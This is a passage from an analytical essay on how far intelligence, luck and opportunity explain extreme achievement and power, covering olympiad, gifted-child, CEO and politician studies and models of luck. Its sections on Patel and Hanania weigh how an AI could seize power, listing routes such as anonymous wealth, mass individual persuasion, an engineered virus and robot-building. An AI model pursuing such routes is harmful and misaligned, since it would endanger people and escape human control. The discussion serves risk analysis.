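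*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) avoided this problem by counting 126 major awards across the sciences and engineering, most of which have no such age limit. About one in 56 gold medallists from the mathematical olympiad had won at least one of these awards between 2010 and 2023. The figure was one in 862 for former undergraduates of Caltech, which had the highest rate of ten leading universities. Roughly one in 150 silver medallists had won an award, so ranking within the olympiad mattered here too.

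The olympiads in other subjects were much worse predictors. Agarwal and colleagues found only one prizewinner from the chemistry olympiad and none from the biology olympiad. This may be because mathematical research resembles a mathematics contest, while success in chemistry and biology depends more on equipment, funding and luck. If so, the mathematics results exaggerate how much test-like ability contributes to achievement in general. But former mathematics contestants also won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than former physics contestants won in any field. The mathematics contest may measure a more general ability, or it may attract more of the ablest students because it is older and needs only pen and paper.

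Medals might also help people by giving them confidence or a place at a good university. Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants who just made the score for a medal with those who just missed it. The two groups have nearly the same ability, so any difference in their later careers would come from the medal. The researchers found no sign that a better medal made a doctorate more likely. The comparison doesn't show whether training for the olympiad made people better mathematicians.

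Still, most of these prizes went to people who had never competed in an olympiad. Former contestants won about 13% of the mathematics prizes and 5% of all the prizes.

### Opportunity and ordinary careers

Chollet's argument depends as much on circumstances as on a plateau, and the olympiad data support the part about circumstances. Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications (29% if their coefficient is converted exactly) and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Coming from a poor country was associated with about the same shortfall as scoring 13 points lower out of 42.

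Agarwal and Gaule can't say why. Contestants from poorer countries may have worse universities, less money or better reasons to choose another career. They may also train harder for the contest, in which case equal scores would not mean equal ability. But the comparison probably understates the effect of poverty, because it leaves out talented children whom nobody noticed in time for the contest.

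Women's careers over the twentieth century show the effect of opportunity even more clearly. In Terman's group, 27% of the men and 4% of the women earned doctorates. Among the top 1% that Stanley's team recruited in the 1970s, 28% of the men and 24% of the women did. Both studies selected for very high ability, so the sixfold increase among women must be mostly due to changes in what women were able and encouraged to do.

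Stanley's participants had unusually good opportunities. Nature (2016) reports that he wanted to help gifted children as well as observe them. In the 1-in-10,000 group, 95% had some form of accelerated education, 57% took college courses while still at school and 49% skipped a grade. A reader commenting on Stewart-Williams's post cites the writer Erik Hoel's objection that these opportunities make the study a poor test of the effects of intelligence alone.

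Hoel is right that ability alone can't explain why 44% earned doctorates. Special schooling is a less convincing explanation for the differences within the top 1%, since those at the bottom of that group were gifted children in the same talent searches, though the highest scorers may have received more help. Ability and opportunity also probably depend on each other, since a 14-year-old benefits from a university course only if they are offered a place and can follow the material.

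Most members of the 1-in-10,000 group had successful but fairly ordinary careers. At 38 they included family doctors, lawyers and software engineers, as well as a gunnery sergeant in the Marines and a regional director of a chauffeur service. Among the 225 who reported their income at about 33, the median was $80,000. A few people accounted for much of what the group produced. Seven of the 320, for example, received more than three-quarters of the group's research funding. Shockley tried to explain the same pattern among scientists.

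Researchers found that former pupils of Hunter College Elementary School, a New York school for children with very high IQs, were well educated and well paid, but none had achieved anything on the scale of a Nobel Prize. In *Genius Revisited Revisited*, Gwern argues that this needs no special explanation, because the sample was small, great achievements are rare, and children who score extremely high when very young tend to score closer to the average later.

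The group of 320 is also too small to show whether very able people are more likely to gain great power. Fourteen of them had founded companies and one was advising the president of the United States on national policy, but none of the positions that Kell and colleagues list comes close to control over a country. Suppose that one American in a million holds that kind of power, and that people in this group were 100 times as likely as anyone else to get it. A sample of 320 would then contain only 0.03 such people on average. To learn whether powerful people are unusually able, researchers have to select powerful people and test them.

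## How able are the most accomplished and the most powerful people?

Researchers who study Nobel laureates, champions or political leaders usually start with people who have already succeeded and look back at their earlier lives. This gives them enough cases, but exposes them to errors they would avoid by following people from childhood.

### Young stars and adult champions

In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, a review in *Science*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) brought together 19 datasets on 34,839 adults at the top of sport, chess, classical music, science and other fields. They concluded that the best young performers and the best adults are mostly different people. In sport, 82% of juniors who competed internationally never did so as adults, and 72% of adult internationals had not competed internationally as juniors. The researchers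 describe the two groups as nearly 90% different people, and report similar figures for the world's top ten chess players, and for top school pupils and top university students in Britain.

The 90% figure depends heavily on how the researchers calculated it, so it may support Chollet less than it seems to. It suggests that the most promising children rarely become the best adults, which might mean early ability counts for little at the top.

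They counted everyone who belonged to either group and worked out what share belonged to both. If P is the share of junior internationals who later competed as adults, and R is the share of adult internationals who had competed as juniors, their formula simplifies to:

share in both groups = 1 / (1/P + 1/R − 1)

With P at 18% and R at 28%, the answer is about 12%. Güllich and colleagues report 13%, and rounding could explain the difference.

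This way of counting makes groups look very different even when being in one strongly predicts being in the other. If half of all junior internationals became adult internationals, and half of all adult internationals had been junior ones, the two groups would still be 67% different. Unequal group sizes also increase the measured difference. The chess comparison included 77 children who had ranked in the top ten for their age, but only 26 adults who had ranked in the senior top ten. Even if all 26 had been among the 77, the groups would have been 66% different.

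Güllich and colleagues say that the top 1% of children in cognitive ability and the top 5% of earners are 99% different people. This is the comparison closest to Chollet's claim. The two groups could never be identical, because the second is five times as large as the first. The table shows what the formula gives for different strengths of the link between ability and earnings, assuming that both follow the normal curve.

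| Correlation between childhood ability and earnings | Share of the top 1% of children who reach the top 5% of earners | Difference between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 26% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

Even if childhood ability and later earnings were perfectly correlated, the groups of very able children and top earners would be 80% different. With a correlation of 0.4, very able children would be five times as likely as other people to become top earners, but the two groups would still be 95% different.

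The reported 99% is the figure we would expect if childhood ability were unrelated to earnings, which would contradict the Nordic records. The discrepancy probably arises because the figure mixes two sources. The forward-looking share comes from 2,329 participants in Stanley's study of gifted American children, while the backward-looking share comes from a separate dataset of almost 3.9 million people. The formula works only if both shares describe the same population, and the forward-looking share would then have to be exactly five times the backward-looking one.

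Güllich and colleagues also give a more useful number, which is how much being a junior star improves a person's chances. Across seven samples with 1.8 million athletes, the odds of becoming an adult international were 49 times as high for junior internationals as for other athletes. The difference in probability is slightly smaller. If 18% of junior internationals succeed, then about 0.45% of other athletes do, which makes the juniors about 40 times as likely to succeed.

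These figures are consistent with the finding that most adult internationals had not competed internationally as juniors. Suppose 950 of 100,000 young athletes compete internationally as juniors. About 171 of them will do so as adults. Only 0.44% of the other 99,050 will, but that is 436 people, or 72% of all adult internationals. Feynman's and Watson's IQ scores illustrated the same effect. Güllich and colleagues accept that early stars have much better odds and say their findings don't conflict with this.

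### A negative link among the very best

Güllich and colleagues also found that, among adults near the top of their fields, the very best had done worse earlier in life than the people who ended up just below them.

| Very best performers | Compared with | Earlier difference |
|---|---|---|
| 508 world-class athletes | 420 national-class athletes | Worse competition results in their teens |
| 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry | 1,595 nominees who never won | Lower citation rankings early in the 28 years before the award or nomination |
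| 45 German Nobel laureates | 307 winners of Germany's top science award | Fewer student scholarships and a longer wait for a first professorship |
| 15 chess players ranked in the world's top 3 | 9 players ranked 4th to 10th | 62 rating points lower at age 14 |

The top three chess players were 48 points stronger than the others at their peak, so the order had reversed. These gaps are modest, since a player with a 62-point advantage would expect to score about 59% in a long match.

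The very best had also tried more things. World-class athletes had, on average, practised two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence, and Nobel laureates had two serious pursuits besides their main one. Güllich and colleagues suggest that variety helps people find the field that suits them, makes them better learners and protects them from burnout and injury. If variety does help people find the right field, that fits Chollet's idea that many gifted people never come across the right problem.

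### Collider bias

Several critics think the negative link is an illusion caused by collider bias. This bias produces a false or reversed association when researchers compare two traits only among people whose selection depended on both. Brassard (2022), in *‘Talented fighters are lazy!’*, explains it with combat sports. People with little talent get into the ring only if they train very hard, while the talented can get there with less training. Among fighters, then, the talented will seem lazy, even if talent and hard work are unrelated in the general population.

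Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) raised this objection to Güllich and colleagues by pointing out that short players do well in the American professional basketball league. Kell and Wai (2019) mention in *Right-Tail Range Restriction* that height has almost no correlation with performance among professional players, and sometimes a negative one. Height still helps in basketball, but a short man gets into the league only if he is exceptionally good at something else.

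The effect can be strong. For example, out of 10,000 young athletes, 100 might become junior stars and 100 adult stars, with 20 in both groups.

| People studied | Junior stars who became adult stars | Others who became adult stars |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 athletes | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 9,900 (0.8%) |
| Only the 180 who were stars at either age | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 80 (100%) |

In the whole population, junior stars are about 25 times as likely as others to become adult stars, but among the 180 they are only a fifth as likely. The difference comes from how the sample was selected. It includes only people who were junior stars or adult stars, so anyone in it who was not a junior star must have been an adult star.

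The researcher Michel Nivard made this criticism of the *Science* review in a passage quoted in *Selektions bias*, a post on the Danish blog Punditokraterne. He argued that in the population, people who perform better early also tend to perform better as adults, but that looking only at the elite reverses this relationship. He called the resulting negative slope "the mechanical consequence of selection". *Studying the Best Can Mislead* (2026) develops the objection with simulations and career data from chess and athletics. Its abstract reports that selection alone can produce apparent trade-offs, and that results depend strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite.

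Güllich and colleagues had anticipated two other statistical objections, range restriction and regression to the mean (the tendency of people with extreme results to get less extreme results the next time). They answered that neither could explain why the link between early and peak performance was negative rather than merely weak. That is a fair answer to both objections, but it doesn't rule out collider bias, which can turn a positive link into a negative one.

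It is less clear that collider bias did produce their result. In the example above, the reversal happens because people can enter the sample through either early or adult success. A reader who made the same criticism on The Common Reader, a literary newsletter, added that researchers could avoid the problem by choosing people for their adult performance alone and then checking whether their early results predict differences among them. Several of the review's comparisons look much like that, since a Nobel nomination or a place in the senior chess top ten depends on adult achievement. If early and adult performance both follow the normal curve and correlate positively, choosing people by adult performance alone weakens the correlation but cannot make it negative.

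Selection could still distort these comparisons in less obvious ways. For example, sports federations may keep supporting former junior stars whose adult results are mediocre, which would fill the national-class group with people who excelled early. The chess result also comes from only 24 players. The negative link is therefore weak evidence about how talent develops, although the critics have not shown that selection accounts for the whole link.

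"Worse when young" can also mislead. Güllich and colleagues say Viswanathan Anand, a former world chess champion, seemed less remarkable in his early years. Another reader of The Common Reader objected that Anand played for India's senior team at 15, won the national championship at 16 and became world junior champion at 17. Güllich and colleagues themselves say that many world-class performers were already ahead of most people their age, and were behind only when compared with other future stars.

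In *Rethinking the Origins of Greatness*, published in Beautiful Minds, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman welcomed the review. He argues that passion, curiosity, self-control and similar qualities multiply one another over time and come to matter more than early signs of talent. That may be true, but the review is poor evidence about intelligence. It directly measures childhood cognitive ability only in the faulty comparison with earnings, and Kaufman also considers earnings a dubious measure of achievement. Its other measures, such as a teenager's race times or a young scientist's citations, depend on a lot besides intelligence.

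### Senators, billionaires and chief executives

Researchers can rarely give powerful people intelligence tests. For people in the United States, Kell and Wai instead used attendance at an elite university as a rough sign of ability. They counted a university as elite if its students' average admission-test score was roughly in the top 1% of the population.

The Senate has fewer seats and more prestige than the House of Representatives, and senators were twice as likely as House members to have attended an elite university, and twice as likely to have attended Harvard. Attendance at an elite university was also more common among 588 billionaires than among 8,649 people worth at least $30 million. This suggests that ability still matters among politicians and multimillionaires, since otherwise the share from elite universities should not keep rising with prestige and wealth.

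But going to Harvard also brings useful friends and prestige, and rich parents make it easier to get in. All of these could help someone enter the Senate or become a billionaire. The comparison therefore shows that something connected with elite universities still helps people near the top, but not whether that something is intelligence.

The Swedish army's test scores are a better measure. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer, 2018) linked the scores of more than a million men to records of who became a chief executive. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114.

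Army psychologists had also interviewed the conscripts and rated personal qualities such as emotional stability and social skill. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5% on a combination of cognitive ability, this rating and height. But managers who scored higher and did not get such a job during the years studied outnumbered these chief executives by more than a hundred to one.

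If one man in 1,000 comes to run a large company, an average IQ of 114 among those men implies a correlation of about 0.28 between ability and whatever gets men the job. That is well below the 0.4 in the worked example. Even so, if the relationship doesn't level off at high IQs, a man with an IQ of 145 would be nine or ten times as likely as men in general to get the job, though his chance would still be only about 1 in 100.

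*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, 2017) used the same army tests to study Sweden's municipal politicians and members of parliament. It found that politicians were on average clearly more able than the people they represented, and that those in higher offices outscored ordinary local councillors. Politicians also scored above their own brothers, so coming from a favoured family can't fully explain their higher scores. However, Swedish parties draw up the candidate lists and may give competence more weight than voters would in a contest between personalities.

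Both Swedish studies found that people at the top were well above average in intelligence, but neither found that they were exceptionally intelligent. John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Keith Simonton (2017) looked for a point beyond which more intelligence makes someone a worse leader. In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, they gave a short intelligence test to 379 middle managers at multinational companies and asked people who worked with them to rate their leadership. The ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell.

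Simonton had predicted such a curve in 1985. On his theory, the best leaders are about 1.2 SD more intelligent than the average member of the group they lead, because people find it hard to understand and identify with someone too far above them. The curve supports the sceptics more than a plateau would, because it suggests that extra intelligence can reduce a person's influence.

The study measured how colleagues saw the managers, not whether the managers made good decisions or gained more power. The managers' average IQ was about 111, so the falling part of the curve depends on a minority of them. If very clever leaders do worse because they are hard to understand, the problem may not affect a system that can adapt what it says to each listener. Experiments on how well AI systems persuade people test that possibility more directly.

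### Authority, trust and the physicists who do not run the world

These studies offer little evidence about the handful of people with the most power. Patel, a podcast host who often interviews AI researchers, argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals, then Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin must be the most intelligent people alive, and Stalin may have been the most intelligent person ever. If it is skill with abstract ideas, then the most powerful people clearly don't have the most of it. Patel suspects that this skill correlates with extreme power even less than height does, though he gives no figures.

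Patel thinks a person becomes powerful by getting large numbers of people to cooperate. Trump has power because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and that government gives its president authority. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy mislead people because they reward strategic reasoning and leave out much of what matters in politics. He doesn't deny that an AI could seek power or have a politician's skills, but he doubts that training AI systems to write code and do other valuable work brings them much closer to having power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary markets, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

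The argument is quite strong. A president who loses an election is just as intelligent after leaving office but can no longer command the army. Authority depends on what other people accept, and they don't automatically give it to the most intelligent person.

A reader of Patel's post replied that a trait can strongly influence power without the most powerful people having the most of it. The reader asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Such a person probably couldn't, just as hardly any of the lowest scorers in the Nordic pay records became top earners. Another reader thought that ten more IQ points would have made Trump less effective, because he succeeds by instinct. Nobody can test that on one man, but it resembles the fall in ratings that Antonakis and his co-authors found above an IQ of 120.

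A simple calculation shows why the reply works. Suppose that power depends equally on five unrelated traits, such as reasoning, charm, ambition, boldness and stamina. Each trait would then correlate with power at 1/√5, or 0.45. The most powerful person in a million would be about 4.75 SD above average on the five traits combined, but would typically be only 2.1 SD above average in reasoning, which is an IQ of 132. The best reasoner in a million would have an IQ of about 171. So the most powerful people would rarely be the best reasoners, even if no other trait mattered more than reasoning. Patel's observation that physicists don't run the world fits this model as well as it fits his own account.

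Less reassuringly, the model implies that an AI could reach a total that almost no one has ever reached without being superhuman on any single trait. If a system were 3 SD above the human average on all five traits, one person in 740 would be as good at any given one, but the system's total would be 6.7 SD above average. Under the normal curve, about one person in 100 billion reaches that total, and roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar point in reply to Patel, suggesting that an AI might combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people. Human physicists and politicians rarely have both.

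Real power is not a simple sum of traits. Top offices are few and legally reserved for people, and voters or soldiers may refuse to obey a machine, however talented. The calculation shows only that the modest intelligence of powerful people does not imply a low limit on what a system with many strengths could achieve.

### Whether social skill counts as intelligence

Other readers told Patel that he had defined intelligence too narrowly, because convincing people is a large part of it. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise count charisma as part of intelligence. A broader measure makes successful people look more exceptional. In the Swedish data, the median chief executive of a large company is in the top 17% on cognitive ability alone, and in the top 5% when the psychologists' rating and height are included. Some of that difference is due to height, which is not a mental skill.

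A superintelligence, as defined here, would also be far better than the best humans at negotiating, judging character and building alliances. Patel's observation about physicists therefore applies less to it than to a system that is brilliant at science and code but poor with people. Whether companies will build that kind of system first depends on what they train it to do, and that can't be predicted from evidence about human leaders.

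His point about authority is harder to dismiss, since authority is not a skill. Some readers answered that AI systems may acquire it without winning an election, because governments and firms already use them in defence, research and the media. Another reader doubted that this would be enough, because even if an AI could talk to every voter individually, people would still need some way to check who had approved its actions. Either way, the AI's power would at first depend on people who could withdraw it.

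### Problems that are too easy or too hard

The political writer Richard Hanania had earlier reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (A paperclip maximizer is a hypothetical AI that turns everything into paperclips, and the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.) Hanania argues that most problems are either too easy or too hard for extra intelligence to help. Understanding that 5 × 5 = 25 might take an IQ of 95, he supposes, but a higher IQ gives no further help. At the other extreme, nobody is clever enough to persuade Xi Jinping to resign and play American football for the Kansas City Chiefs. In his view, people overrate intelligence because they pay most attention to the narrow band of problems in between, where a genius succeeds and an ordinary clever person fails.

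Hanania thinks taking over the world is one of the problems that are too hard. An AI would have to predict how political, economic and other systems affect one another, and it could not properly test its predictions without the control it was trying to gain. If it went step by step, each step would be harder than the last, because manipulating a few engineers is much easier than taking over a state. The delay would also give people and rival AI systems time to respond. An intelligent machine might conclude that it was better off making paperclips efficiently than trying to take over. Hanania said at the outset that he had low confidence in all this.

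The weak point is that the band's edges move. In 1800 no human could have travelled to the Moon or cured a bacterial infection with a pill, and a survey of human abilities at the time would have classed both as impossible. Human experience shows which problems people have failed to solve, but not which of them something more capable would also fail to solve. Xi's football career may be impossible for any intelligence, but people have often gained power, some of them starting with very little.

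In a follow-up article, Hanania conceded several points to readers. One reader imagined an AI that made a fortune online without revealing what it was, as the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin did, and then talked separately with every person on the internet. Hanania found this convincing as a step toward greater power. He had no settled answer to the argument that speed of thought alone would give a machine an advantage.

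Hanania quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker on thinking speed. Pinker had asked what a much faster Einstein would achieve. Einstein proposed a world government in the early 1950s as the only way to avoid destruction, and Pinker doubts that producing such advice in seconds would make it any wiser. The logician Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear bombing unless it submitted to a world government. Hanania called Pinker's case a better version of his own. It is a useful warning against assuming that brilliance in physics or logic carries over to politics. But two misjudgements don't show how closely intelligence and political judgement are related, and the Swedish politicians' scores suggest that they are at least not opposed.

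Hanania's largest concession was to readers who said that killing people is easier than controlling them. A president can launch nuclear weapons without understanding the millions of people they would kill, and an AI could spread an engineered virus without an accurate model of world politics. Hanania agreed, and said that complexity now seemed the wrong way to think about the problem. Such an attack also wouldn't require much authority or trust, so Patel's argument doesn't rule it out. But to dominate afterwards, the AI would have to keep its power stations, factories and computers running without most of the people who run them today. One reader suggested that it would develop humanoid robots before attacking. Another suggested that it would vaccinate a few people under its control and have them build robots for it.

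## Models of luck and compounding advantages

Adding up traits, as in the five-trait calculation, helps explain why the most powerful people are rarely the best reasoners, but it doesn't explain why achievement is so unequal. Daniel and Todd give two examples in *How much does performance differ between people*. Among start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, the top 0.5% account for more than two-thirds of the total value. Among bestselling authors, the top 1% stay on the *New York Times* list more than 25 times as long as the median author. Scores on ability tests are much less unequal. Either several modest advantages multiply one another, or luck accounts for much of the inequality in achievement.

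### Shockley's product of factors

William Shockley, one of the two future Nobel laureates whom Terman had turned down, counted the publications of people in research laboratories. He reported in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) that some produced new science at least fifty times as fast as others.

*William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers* lists eight things that Shockley suggested a researcher must do to publish a paper: think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with the changes a journal demands. In his model, a person's output is proportional to the product of their abilities at all eight.

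| Researcher | Output compared with average |
|---|---|
| 50% better on all eight factors | 25.6 times |
| 50% better on seven, average on one | 17 times |
| 50% better on seven, 5% of average on one | 0.85 times |
| Three times as good on one, average on seven | 3 times |

The same rule can therefore produce both prodigies and brilliant people who achieve little. Someone who is superb at seven of these things but hardly ever submits a paper will publish less than an average colleague.

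Enormous output need not be extremely rare either. Suppose the factors are unrelated and someone 1 SD above average on one of them is 50% better at it. About one researcher in 430 would then produce at least 25 times as much as the median researcher, usually through a mixture of larger and smaller advantages. Each factor would have a correlation of only 0.35 with the logarithm of output. Yet the benefit of improving a factor would not level off, because doubling any factor would double output, however high that factor already was. Researchers who were already good at everything else would gain the most papers.

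Shockley also noticed that pay varies less than output among researchers. The best researcher might earn 50% to 100% more than the average one while producing ten times as much. Income records like the Nordic ones may therefore understate how much the most productive people contribute.

Other processes would produce the same lopsided distribution, so we can't infer from its shape which process is at work. Several readers of the post on Shockley's paper mentioned the Matthew effect, in which early credit brings money and collaborators, which bring more credit. Another reader pointed out that a researcher who is bad at one step can find a partner who is good at it. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) adds that citations could be very unequal even if scientific ability is not, for instance if everyone cited the paper that already had the most citations.

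### A simulation in which average people win

Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda (2018), in *Talent vs Luck*, built a simulation in which luck dominates. It works as follows:

1. The program places 1,000 people at random on a map, where they stay for the whole run. Each has a fixed talent between 0 and 1, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and an SD of 0.1, and starts with 10 units of capital.
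2. Around them, 500 events drift at random, half of them lucky and half unlucky.
3. Anyone who meets an unlucky event loses half their capital, whatever their talent.
4. Anyone who meets a lucky event doubles their capital with a probability equal to their talent, so a person with a talent of 0.6 profits from 60% of lucky events.
5. The program repeats this every six months for 40 years.

In a typical run, the richest person ended with 2,560 units and had a talent of 0.61, almost exactly average. The most talented person, at 0.89, ended with 0.625 units. Over 10,000 runs, the richest person's talent averaged 0.667, or two-thirds of a standard deviation above the mean. Pluchino and colleagues concluded that luck matters more than talent for reaching very high levels of success.

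They also mistakenly stated that the chance of coming top peaks at a talent of about 0.66 and then falls quickly. Their curve shows how talent was distributed among the winners, and many winners are near 0.66 because many people are, as the paper explains elsewhere. Dividing the curve by the number of people at each level of talent gives each person's chance, which rises almost to the top of the scale. Someone with a talent of 0.8 is about 3.3 times as likely to win as someone at 0.6. The most talented people also finished with 63 units on average, compared with 33 for people of average talent.

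The model's rules give talent a small role. A person with a talent of 0.9 profits from 90% of lucky events, compared with 60% for a person with a talent of 0.6, so even exceptional talent brings only 1.5 times as many gains. Talent doesn't help people find opportunities, avoid accidents or gain more from each opportunity they use. Because lucky and unlucky events are equally common, even a perfectly talented person would typically just break even.

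The result also depends on how much talent varies. When Pluchino and colleagues doubled the SD of talent to 0.2, the most successful person in 100 runs had a talent of 0.97 and finished with 655,360 units. They don't derive the original SD of 0.1 from measurements of real people. With that SD, winners were only two-thirds of an SD above average in talent, about what a correlation of 0.2 between talent and success would produce among 1,000 people. In effect, they assumed a link half as strong as the correlation of 0.4 that fits the Finnish pay records. The simulation shows that luck can hide talent at the top, but it doesn't measure how much luck there is in real careers.

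### When extreme success is a warning

In 2012, Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu found that people or firms with moderately high performance can have greater expected skill than those at the very top, as Denrell summarises the result in *Top performance and strategic opportunities*. This is because success raises the chance of further success more in some settings than in others, and an observer may not know which setting produced a given success.

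Suppose 1,000 musicians work in a genre where sales depend only on ability, and the best 100 sell well. Another 1,000 work in a genre where early fame brings more fame, and chance alone turns 20 of them into huge stars. A talent scout who sees only the sales figures should sign the musicians who sell well rather than the huge stars, because those who sell well are all in the top tenth for ability, while the stars' ability is average. In Denrell and Liu's less extreme model, ability always affects performance, but people differ less in ability than in how strongly early success leads to more success.

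*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes evidence from 8,297 acts in the American singles chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to get no higher than about 40th to 45th place. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted position for their next single.

Liu and Tsay also use the Swedish pay plateau as an illustration. That reading is possible, but the lack of a plateau in Finland and Norway makes it a shaky example. In a later paper, *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, Denrell and Liu write that the 2012 mechanism doesn't apply when observers already know that success in an industry strongly reinforces itself. In their newer model, expected quality falls only in the middle of the range of outcomes and rises again at the top. They found this pattern in action and adventure films,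 whose average ratings rose, fell and rose again as sales increased, but not in dramas.

Liu and Tsay describe another way a weaker competitor can win, which James March modelled in 1991. In his model, each firm's result is drawn from a bell curve with its own average and spread. As more firms compete, the winner is more likely to be the firm with the widest spread, even if its average is poor. If people work the same way, those at the very top of a large field may include many who took big risks and were lucky, while more careful and perhaps cleverer people did well without becoming famous.

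None of this tests Chollet's claim, for the same reason the Swedish plateau doesn't. In the two-genre example, greater ability never hurts a musician and often helps, even though the biggest stars are of only average ability.

### The same songs in eight worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran several copies of the same music market to see how much of a song's success was luck, a test nobody can run on a real career. On their website, 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors chose without knowing what others had done, and their downloads served as the measure of each song's quality. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

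All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, but they ended up with different hits. The popular songs were also more popular, and the unpopular songs less popular, than they were among visitors who chose independently. Both effects grew in a second experiment, in which the website listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them in a grid. In one world, a song of medium quality took an early lead and became the biggest hit.

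Salganik and colleagues found in this experiment that better songs did better on average. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, though almost any other result was possible. Pluchino and colleagues contradict this finding when they cite the experiment as showing that a song's success was not correlated with its quality. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and critics also play a part.

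*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 people, in which visitors saw a reversed popularity ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole. False early popularity can greatly increase a product's success without eliminating the effect of quality.

### Separating a scientist's ability from luck

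In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to measure how much luck and ability each contribute to success in science. They studied 2,887 physicists who had been publishing for at least 20 years, and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Physicists tend to have their biggest success early or in mid-career mainly because they publish most then.

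If luck were everything, any two physicists with the same number of papers would have the same prospects, but the data ruled this out. Some people's papers were consistently cited more. Sinatra and colleagues therefore modelled a paper's impact as

impact = Q × p

where Q is a fixed number for each scientist and p is the luck of the project, drawn afresh for every paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of luck is 0.93 and the variance of Q is 0.21. A project 1 SD luckier than average gets about 2.6 times as many citations, while a scientist 1 SD above average in Q gets about 1.6 times as many.

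Luck therefore dominates the outcome of any single paper but averages out over a career. The table applies their variances to each scientist's average result, measured as the mean logarithm of citations.

| Papers per scientist | Share of differences due to Q | Share due to luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 82% |
| 10 | 69% | 31% |
| 100 | 96% | 4% |

Q also affects how much a scientist gains from writing more papers. A scientist with a Q of 1.2 who writes 100 papers can expect the best one to get about 30 citations, compared with 250 for a scientist with a Q of 10. Writing twice as many papers would add about seven citations to the first scientist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's.

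Q seems to stay stable over a scientist's career. For 95% of 823 scientists with at least 50 papers, the values from the first and second halves of their careers differed by no more than chance would explain. Ranking physicists by Q also identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations or number of papers. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found that the same model fits creative careers. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) found that the model doesn't capture how impact changes within a career, though it still explains differences between scientists.

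But Q doesn't measure intelligence. Sinatra and colleagues say that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected other things about a scientist, and that they don't know how much education or a good institution contributes to it. Their sample also leaves out everyone who gave up science early. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) challenges the model, arguing that scientists who copy citations at random could produce the same pattern. Misprints that spread from one reference list to another suggest that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers.

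### More than one career

Nobody designed these models for AI, so applying them to it requires inference. The biggest difference is that a person has only one career, while an AI system may be able to retry a task many times or run many attempts at once.

In the worked example with a correlation of 0.4, a person with an IQ of 145 has a 2.5% chance of reaching the top level of success, and a person with an IQ of 100 has a 0.05% chance. If each could live 100 independent careers, their chances of succeeding at least once would be 92% and 5%, so an advantage that is hard to notice in individual lives would become obvious. Attempts by one AI system would not be fully independent, however, because its copies would share blind spots.

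Repetition is also a poor substitute for quality. In Sinatra and colleagues' model, a scientist with a typical Q of about 2.5 would have to write roughly 14,000 papers for their best to match the best of 100 papers by someone with a Q of 10. No person could write that many, though an automated system perhaps could. It would also have to recognise the best of its 14,000 results, which is one of Shockley's eight hurdles.

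Engineers might also improve an AI system on several of those hurdles at once, which few people can do for themselves. The gains could be very large, but they have a ceiling if each factor is the chance of clearing a hurdle. Suppose an average researcher clears each of the eight hurdles half the time, so that one idea in 256 becomes a paper. A system that always cleared all eight would produce 256 times as many papers from the same number of ideas. If it always cleared seven but cleared the eighth only 1% of the time, it would produce only 2.6 times as many. *Leaky Pipelines* makes the general point that when several stages improve, the remaining ones become a severe bottleneck. The bottleneck might be a slow experiment or another person's permission, and greater intelligence might do little to speed up either.

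If early success makes later success more likely, an AI system that gets ahead early could have an advantage over a more intelligent one that arrives later. Denrell and Liu note that an early lead can allow an inferior product to dominate a market, although better products that arrive later sometimes overtake it.

Retrying works best when failure does little harm. A system can discard a thousand failed proofs and lose little, but a failed attempt to seize power would alert everyone who could stop the next one.

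## Contests: how far greater skill decides games, forecasts and persuasion

Success in a career depends on luck, money and other people's decisions as well as skill, so it is hard to tell how much skill alone contributes. The effect of skill is much easier to measure in contests with fixed rules, many rounds and a clear result.

### What a skill gap is worth

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

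expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

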